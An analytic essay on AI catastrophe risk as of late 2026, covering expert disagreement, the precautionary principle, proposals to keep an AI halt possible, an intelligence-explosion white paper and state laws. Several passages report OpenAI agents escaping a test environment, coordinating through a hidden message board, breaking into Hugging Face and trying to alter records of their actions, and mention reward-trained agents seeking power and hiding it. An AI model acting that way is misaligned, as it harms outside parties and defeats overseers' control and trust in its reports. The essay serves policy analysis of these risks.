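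A single probability can also hide how much an expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least one in six and at most four in six, and a reasonable estimate from the sides already seen is one in three. An expert who gives a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence both for and against it, or hardly any evidence. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side. He accepts that the mathematical methods for combining such answers sometimes give paradoxical results. The questions are useful even without those methods, because research is more likely to help if the experts know little than if they have weighed a lot of evidence and still disagree.

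### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why experts disagree. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at the project's funder and by others in the effective altruism movement, so neither group was a random sample. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and discussion, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

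The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worriers' from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants attributed the changes in their estimates to something other than the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

The groups also agreed on much about the technology. Both saw about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the worriers. But the median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes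 slowly, while the worriers started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

Participants looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would report that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI in 2026, which was a related demonstration, and it would be useful to know whether it changed the sceptics' minds.

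This sort of stubbornness is common but not universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34 per cent of the responses reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The disagreement matters less for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Suppose both groups accept that a catastrophe would cost $8 quadrillion and that a measure would avert a tenth of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.12 per cent, the measure is worth $960 billion, and if it is 20 per cent, the measure is worth $160 trillion. Both groups should support a safety programme that costs $10 billion, but they would disagree about a long worldwide halt to AI development if it cost several trillion. They could also disagree about the safety programme if they had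 different views of how well it would work.

### The precautionary principle

Many governments have adopted the precautionary principle, which seems to avoid these calculations. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this form, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with the threshold rule, which does not require *p* to be near 100 per cent. The weak form rules out the common demand for proof before any action, although critics call it a truism.

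That demand applies a scientific standard of proof to a policy decision. Hansson explains that scientists set a high standard to keep errors out of textbooks, whereas a policymaker may need to act on a suspicion that falls short of it. Researchers can also miss serious harms. As a rule of thumb, studies of human populations cannot reliably detect an increase of less than about a tenth in the rate of a disease. If 10 per cent of people would die of the disease anyway, a chemical could kill one in every hundred people exposed to it without being detected. That is a thousand times the risk of one in 100,000 that regulators often treat as negligible.

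Strong forms of the principle go further. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, held that activities should not proceed unless people fully understand their potential adverse effects. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, from a group of scientists and campaigners, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it would forbid releasing a persistent gene drive, because the drive might damage an ecosystem, and also forbid withholding it, because hundreds of thousands of people might then die of malaria. Sunstein thought people find the strong form helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. A defender could reply that the principle applies only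 to new activities, so it never forbids leaving things alone. That removes the contradiction, but only by ignoring the people whom the existing situation harms.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version, in which a government should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if three conditions hold: it has no reliable probabilities, it cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results. Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic, which excludes the mugger's threat. Mirror bacteria fit these conditions well, because making them offers little benefit and might be disastrous. Gene drives fail the second condition, because people who live with malaria care a great deal about what they would gain. Superintelligence is a disputed case, because people who are dying may value its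 possible benefits much more than healthy people do.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, kept the principle more general in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) but added two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the precaution with the least serious drawbacks among those that pass. If a government banned anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, a ban on superintelligence would fail the consistency test, because it could conceivably leave humanity unable to stop a plague. The government would then have to demand better evidence, such as a plausible mechanism, and see whether the danger of building superintelligence meets that standard while the danger of banning it does not. This answers Sunstein's objection, but the government still has to judge how strong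 the evidence is. For mirror life, efficiency favours banning mirror bacteria rather than all mirror molecules, many of which are useful.

### Judging the person who warns

Officials often can't assess the evidence themselves. Lohn suggests that judging an expert's reliability may be easier than judging whether the expert's claim is true, as with a witness in court. A jury learns little from an unreliable witness, but the witness's unreliability doesn't show that the accused is innocent. Similarly, discrediting someone who gives a warning doesn't show that the technology is safe.

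The weight a warning deserves depends on how likely the expert would be to give it if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. Suppose an official initially puts the danger at 2 per cent. A warning from a careful expert, who would warn of 90 per cent of real dangers and 5 per cent of imaginary ones, raises that estimate to 27 per cent. If the expert would warn of the same share of real dangers but 30 per cent of imaginary ones, the estimate rises only to 6 per cent. A warning from somebody who warns about everything leaves it at 2 per cent, although their argument may still be worth checking.

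Expertise counts only for the claims it covers, and interests on both sides matter too. Campaigners may need donations, researchers may want grants, and manufacturers want sales. A warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's own interests. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that rubber seals might fail in cold weather. Their employer depended on NASA for the contract, so they had little to gain by objecting. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that they had no large statistical trials to rely on. Their probabilities, like those for AI, came from expert judgement.

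A forecaster's good past record is useful mainly when the new question resembles the old ones. The analyst Meredith Whitney became famous in 2007 for warning about the American bank Citigroup before the financial crisis. In 2010 she predicted dozens of large defaults by American cities and other local governments within a year, and they did not happen. The tournament results described earlier also showed almost no link between short-range accuracy and people's views on long-term risks.

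Someone who gives a warning should also be able to say what would change their mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, both the worried group and the sceptical group could name such events, and one of the most informative for each was whether their own peers would change their views. That suggests people in each group influence one another, so ten experts on either side who talk to each other every day should count for much less than ten who reached the same view separately.

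In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy looked for features that neglected warnings share. Their cases include Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Bernard Madoff's fraud and Whitney's warning about the banks. They assess the person giving the warning, the warning itself, its audience and its critics. The person is typically a recognised expert who relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. The warning often concerns something that has never happened or sounds outlandish. The audience may include nobody clearly responsible for acting, and the critics may have a stake in the accepted view or lack the relevant expertise.

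These criteria help an official notice bad reasons for dismissing a warning. They are weaker evidence that a warning is right, because Clarke and Eddy derived them from disasters that happened. Warnings that proved false may have come just as often from anxious, data-driven experts making outlandish claims.

### False alarms and trust

A government that follows the threshold rule will act on many false alarms. Suppose it receives 100 unrelated warnings, each with a 3 per cent chance of being right and with the costs in the first example. Acting on all of them costs $100 billion, and on average 97 turn out to be false. The harms predicted by the other three would have cost $3 trillion, and the government averts a tenth of that, or $300 billion. The policy saves three times what it costs, though the public will mostly see the 97 false alarms.

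Those mistakes could make people ignore the next warning. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent enough to study. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes had missed South Carolina and found that the unnecessary evacuation orders had little effect on people's willingness to leave next time. In laboratory experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), more false alarms reduced trust only modestly, and giving people the probability of bad weather improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

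Acting on a warning about a new technology costs far more than acting on a weather warning, and the warning may take decades to prove right or wrong. The loss of trust after a false alarm could be smaller, because few people remember a warning for that long, or larger, because the sacrifice was greater. An official can include this loss of trust in the cost of acting. If a false alarm would do $500 million of harm by weakening later warnings, the threshold in the first example rises from 1 per cent to about 1.5. The experiments also suggest that stating the probability at the time of the warning can limit the damage. A government that announces a 3 per cent risk has told the public in advance that the harm will probably not happen, so it will have less to explain if nothing happens than if it had announced a coming disaster.

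## Is the chance to restrain advanced AI running out?

A government that sees no need to restrict AI development today may still want to be able to do so later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so the paper comes from one side of the dispute. But Barnett argues only for keeping a halt possible, and someone who opposes a halt could still agree with that.

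### The regime that would have to work

A point of no return depends on what people could do to prevent the outcome, so Barnett first describes a way to restrain AI. Countries would agree to ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and inspect one another. They would also restrict research into training powerful models with less computing power. People could keep using the AI that already existed.

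The ban would apply to training because training is easier to detect than use. A company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, officials would have to watch even small clusters. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes any model that could substantially help to build a more harmful one. A model that can automate AI research would therefore be too dangerous to allow, even if it could not seize power itself.

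Barnett lists 15 ways in which this regime could become unworkable and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Nobody can track existing chips; nobody can track new ones | Someone defeats the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI | Training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research | |
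| Dangerous models | Development; public release; release of a model that can survive unaided | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The first hardware problem is chips already in use. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which would help inspectors. But smuggled chips may leave no records, and a country that expects a ban might stockpile chips. The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If there were 10 million AI chips and inspectors found 99 per cent of them, the other 100,000 could be enough to train a leading model.

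Better algorithms would undermine the limits on training. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, with estimates of the improvement ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can't find clusters of ten. A hidden cluster of ten could train that model a little over six years from now if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, or about twenty months from now if they improve 60-fold. Nobody can take back a published discovery, so Barnett rates this pathway almost impossible to reverse.

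Developing a dangerous model gets the same rating, even if its maker never releases it. The maker could delete the model but could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

One political problem is that a government might refuse to let rivals inspect its military data centres. Barnett rates this as reversible. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. But a reversible failure can have a permanent result if someone trains a dangerous model in the meantime. Barnett judges that eight of the other 14 pathways could directly cause that, including two of the four reversible ones.

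These ratings are one researcher's judgements, without probabilities or dates. All five of the worst ratings go to technical developments. Barnett considers dependence on AI difficult to reverse, but short of almost impossible. Alfour takes a harsher view and claims that the soft point of no return is about as irrecoverable as the hard one.

### Acting without a visible threshold

Barnett accepts that none of these pathways has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous progress on its own. People may discover only afterwards that they have crossed a threshold. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer signs.

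By itself, this reasoning would have applied just as well in 2016 and will apply just as well in 2036, because a threshold that nobody can see might always be just ahead. It is therefore a good argument only for measures that impose so little burden that they are worth taking whatever the date. Most of Barnett's proposals are of this kind. Governments would locate stockpiles of AI chips, require new chips to report where they are, and keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries. They would also fund research into monitoring, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and encourage the United States and China to share information.

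Barnett calls the costs relatively small but doesn't estimate them, and some would fall unevenly. One suggestion is to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to track but would also give those companies more power over everyone else.

People can support this kind of preparation without wanting a halt. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 473* that RAND has advised the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. RAND's strategy includes learning who has how much computing power and building technology to verify possible agreements. Its stated purpose is to secure both an American advantage and humanity's survival.

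### The 2026 white paper

The pathway that has worried people most in 2026 is the automation of AI research. It could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress that would have taken years takes months or less. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Chan and Winter's co-authors include the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

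Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They also estimate that OpenAI's computing power could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and they divide that by the 500,000 or so tokens that models used in one set of tests on work limited to eight hours. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

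A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder to find. Chan and colleagues represent the quality of AI software by *A* and the amount of research labour by *E*, and assume that

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They assume that *E* grows in proportion to *A* once AI does all the research. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning *r* = λ/β is above 1. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research.

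The next table shows how long nine doublings of *A* would take if the first took four and a half months, roughly today's pace. The last two rows keep the same β and change λ.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (central estimate) | 76% | 17 months |
| 1 | 100% | 40 months |
| 0.73 | 121% | About 8 years |

In the first row, progress after 17 months would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth would take about five weeks. In the last row, it would have slowed to less than a fifth of today's pace. The evidence does not rule out either, because Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent ranges extend below 1 for two of the three areas, and the lower end of one is 0.73. The formula must also fail eventually, because with the central estimate it gives infinite progress less than two months after the nine doublings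 end.

### The brakes that its authors concede

Chan and colleagues discuss several reasons why the explosion might not happen. Their estimate of *r* may be too high, because computing power was growing rapidly when researchers collected the data, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, so they could also be too low.

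Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Nobody has settled whether those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. Data could also run short, especially in subjects such as biology, where a model can't check its own answers quickly. And if AI can do everything except a few essential tasks, those tasks may delay the rest.

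Training takes time too, currently three months or more for a leading model. In the table's first row, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months. To sustain the predicted acceleration, developers would soon have to improve existing models between training runs or make the runs much shorter. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far either could go. They refer readers to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) for the theory of how the time between rounds of research affects the speed of progress.

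Even if AI software improved explosively, the rest of the world might change more slowly. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it did at most other things. Laboratories would still have to run physical experiments, and factories would still need materials. AI might also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues still consider the possible harm serious enough for governments to prepare for it. They cite an early sign of trouble in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

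That is good evidence that companies can already lose control of their agents temporarily, but weaker evidence that they couldn't regain it, because OpenAI did. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

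### Warnings from the industry

AI company staff had already asked for help in slowing down. Their July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them. The total later passed 1,300.

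The signers wanted the ability to slow down, much as Barnett does, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that their statement did not call for a pause. They went to Washington because no company or country could slow the race alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. A company that slows down alone loses ground, so each keeps going even if all would prefer to slow down together.

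Companies can still slow down alone to some extent, but such a pause lasts only as long as the company wants it to. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

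Paul Christiano gave a more urgent warning. He helped invent the method that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years. His two main reasons were that automated research could speed up very soon and that companies train agents to maximise reward, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

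By November his figures were higher. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI would disrupt people's lives by leaving them dead, enslaved or caught up in the consequences. That covers more outcomes than the September estimate, so the two are not directly comparable. If they described the same event, the rise would be unusual but not absurd, since a person whose 4 per cent estimate is well judged should expect it to reach 20 per cent at some point at most one time in five.

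Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano also sees a one in three chance that, on the current path, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise a rival could steal the technology, and competition would then keep the companies from slowing down even if their models became dangerous.

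His warning carries some extra weight because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and safely, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Wilkins objects that someone who believed the warning would not help run an AI company. Christiano had answered this in September, writing that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, which is a coherent reason for joining, though it may be wrong.

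Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, goes furthest in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent and wants a pause now. He does not claim the figure is precise, and chose it partly to show that experts still disagree about the most basic questions. He expects them to go on disagreeing until it is too late to change course.

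This is Collingridge's dilemma in its strongest form. But an unsettled dispute doesn't justify a probability of 50 per cent, since someone equally unsure might choose 5 or 80. Irving's claim that the answers will come too late is also a forecast, more plausible for some questions than for others. Companies could find out fairly soon whether a shortage of computing power slows their research, but building a superintelligence to test whether people can control it would be unsafe unless they were already sure that people could.

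These warnings are not independent. Pachocki and Clark put their names to both the employees' statement and the white paper, and Christiano cites Pachocki. Staff at the companies also have mixed motives. They would gain from slower competition and from rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, but many would lose money if development stopped. Evidence that they can show outsiders therefore matters more than how many of them signed.

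### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, and people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them.

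Dangerous uses of AI tend to spread most slowly because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators pay attention. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. On this view, a model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to how soon people will trust it with important decisions.

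Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must end up in charge. In their view, people get their power more from their tools and institutions than from their brains, and can use AI as another tool. They expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. They think companies can keep AI under control with ordinary engineering, such as limited permissions, monitoring and circuit breakers, without first solving alignment in general.

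They therefore favour resilience, making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents, over trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. For example, it is hard to stop a model from writing a fraudulent email, because a harmless business email may look the same. It is easier to improve the filters that catch such emails. They warn that restricting AI to a few licensed developers would reduce competition and make everyone depend on those developers' security.

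Narayanan and Kapoor separate what AI can do from how quickly it changes the world, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not refute their view. But the main delay they describe, slow adoption, is shortest inside AI companies. A hospital has to buy a system, test it and retrain its staff, while an AI company can use its own new model the day it is finished, on digital work whose results it can measure. An intelligence explosion would need only one such adopter. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents also reached an outside organisation where no one had adopted them.

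In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article in the magazine Asterisk that they wrote with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one, but they still disagreed about how likely one is.

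Other sceptics accept that an explosion is possible but doubt that it is close. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July, Ord says transformative AI is probably about a decade away, but he still finds an explosion credible. His main advice is to plan for a wide range of dates. Someone with this view could support Barnett's cheaper measures while opposing an immediate halt.

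### What restraint would give up

If AI progress brings cures for major diseases, delaying it will mean more deaths. Barnett's regime would keep some of the benefits, because people could keep using existing models. But that depends on reliable monitoring. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and let rivals check that the chips had no power, which would take away today's benefits as well as future ones.

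Delay could also weaken defences. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. This is a good argument if attackers will have strong AI anyway, but a poor one if the defensive model itself creates the danger, for example because someone steals it. Pachocki also warned against letting the argument become an excuse for recklessness.

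A pause might be hard to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), published on LessWrong, argues that recent progress depends on a rush of investment. If a pause frightened investors away, the money might not come back, leaving only slow improvements in chips to drive progress. Wolajacy also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, a value judgement that many people would not share. The claim about investment is easier to test. If it is right, AI may be easier to stop than Barnett fears and harder to restart than advocates of a pause expect.

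A halt by one country would achieve little if its rivals continued, so restraint requires verification, which takes powerful governments. Barnett suggests that inspectors might have to track AI researchers and interview them regularly. As a last resort, states might attack facilities that broke the rules. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. Without restraint, though, a state or company that controlled an intelligence explosion could become too powerful for courts, legislatures or rival states to check. A government that wants to limit both dangers would have to let outsiders inspect its own AI programme as well as private ones.

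### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments have mostly asked AI companies to explain what they are doing. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a financial news site. Illinois has passed a similar law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster reports will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

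In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws called the recent behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot". Under their laws, officials would learn more about such behaviour, but there would be no limit on how fast a company automates its research. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, though this power is less useful against a system that a company uses only internally.

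Companies' internal use of AI is the biggest gap. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't cover automated AI research adequately or don't specify what companies must measure. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people and computing power. Some companies already publish part of this information, but they choose what to include.

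In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and certain systems that might lead to it, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Reason*. The Next Web reported that Anthropic circulated a much milder proposal, under which the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If Barnett is right that nobody can see the threshold in advance, officials could rarely prove such a risk in time. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, which would have overridden some state laws.

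International progress has been slower. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and many organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit and how to enforce the limits. A year later, Chan and colleagues were still recommending that countries negotiate agreements on dangerous AI and fund research into how to verify them. With less than four weeks left, governments look very likely to miss the deadline. This suggests that an international agreement takes longer than the 15 months the call's supporters allowed, though it will not show that agreement is impossible.

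Even ordinary laws are slow compared with the pace in the white paper. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and companies have had about a year to prepare for it. If legislators passed a similar law on the day AI took over all AI research, about 12 of the 17 months in the white paper's central case would be gone before the law took effect. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare emergency powers and procedures in advance.

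### Measured, judged and assumed

Both the warnings and the sceptics' case combine recorded facts, judgements that go beyond the data, and untested assumptions. The table sorts the most important premises.

| Premise | Standing | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of AI research | Measured, by the companies | Auditors confirm the figures | Auditors find that people still do the essential work |
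| AI agents sometimes escape their limits | Measured | Further escapes despite better safeguards | Several years of heavy use without another |
| Automated research would keep accelerating | Judged, from limited data | Faster progress with no extra computing power | Progress that stalls without more chips |
| People would lose control of a superintelligence | Judged | Stronger models that hide their aims from the best tests | Control methods that keep working as models improve |
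| Twice the software quality gives twice the research labour | Assumed, in the white paper's model | Better models that speed up research in proportion | Many more AI researchers but few more discoveries |
| Slow adoption would leave time to respond | Assumed, by sceptics | Strong AI that takes years to affect other industries | Serious harm before most organisations have adopted it |
| States would use powers of restraint fairly | Assumed, by supporters of restraint | Inspections that treat all companies alike | Rules that protect a favoured company |

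An AI company could help with the third row by giving some research teams much less computing power but the same AI assistants, and measuring how much their progress slowed. A large slowdown would be evidence against a software explosion and should reassure people such as Christiano. If the slowdown were small, sceptics would have to rely more on slow adoption outside the laboratories. The teams would need to work on methods for large models, because results from small models might not carry over to large ones.

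Sceptics should also become more worried if an escaped AI system kept itself running for weeks despite determined efforts to shut it down, which would be much stronger evidence than the Hugging Face break-in. People who give warnings should become less worried if AI did nearly all the research at a leading company for a couple of years and progress continued at its earlier pace. In the white paper's central case, progress would have sped up more than tenfold by then.

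The companies hold most of this evidence and have reasons to release the parts that suit them. A government that required them to report it would learn something useful whichever side is right. Evidence for the fourth row is harder to interpret, because success at controlling today's models may not carry over to much more capable ones.
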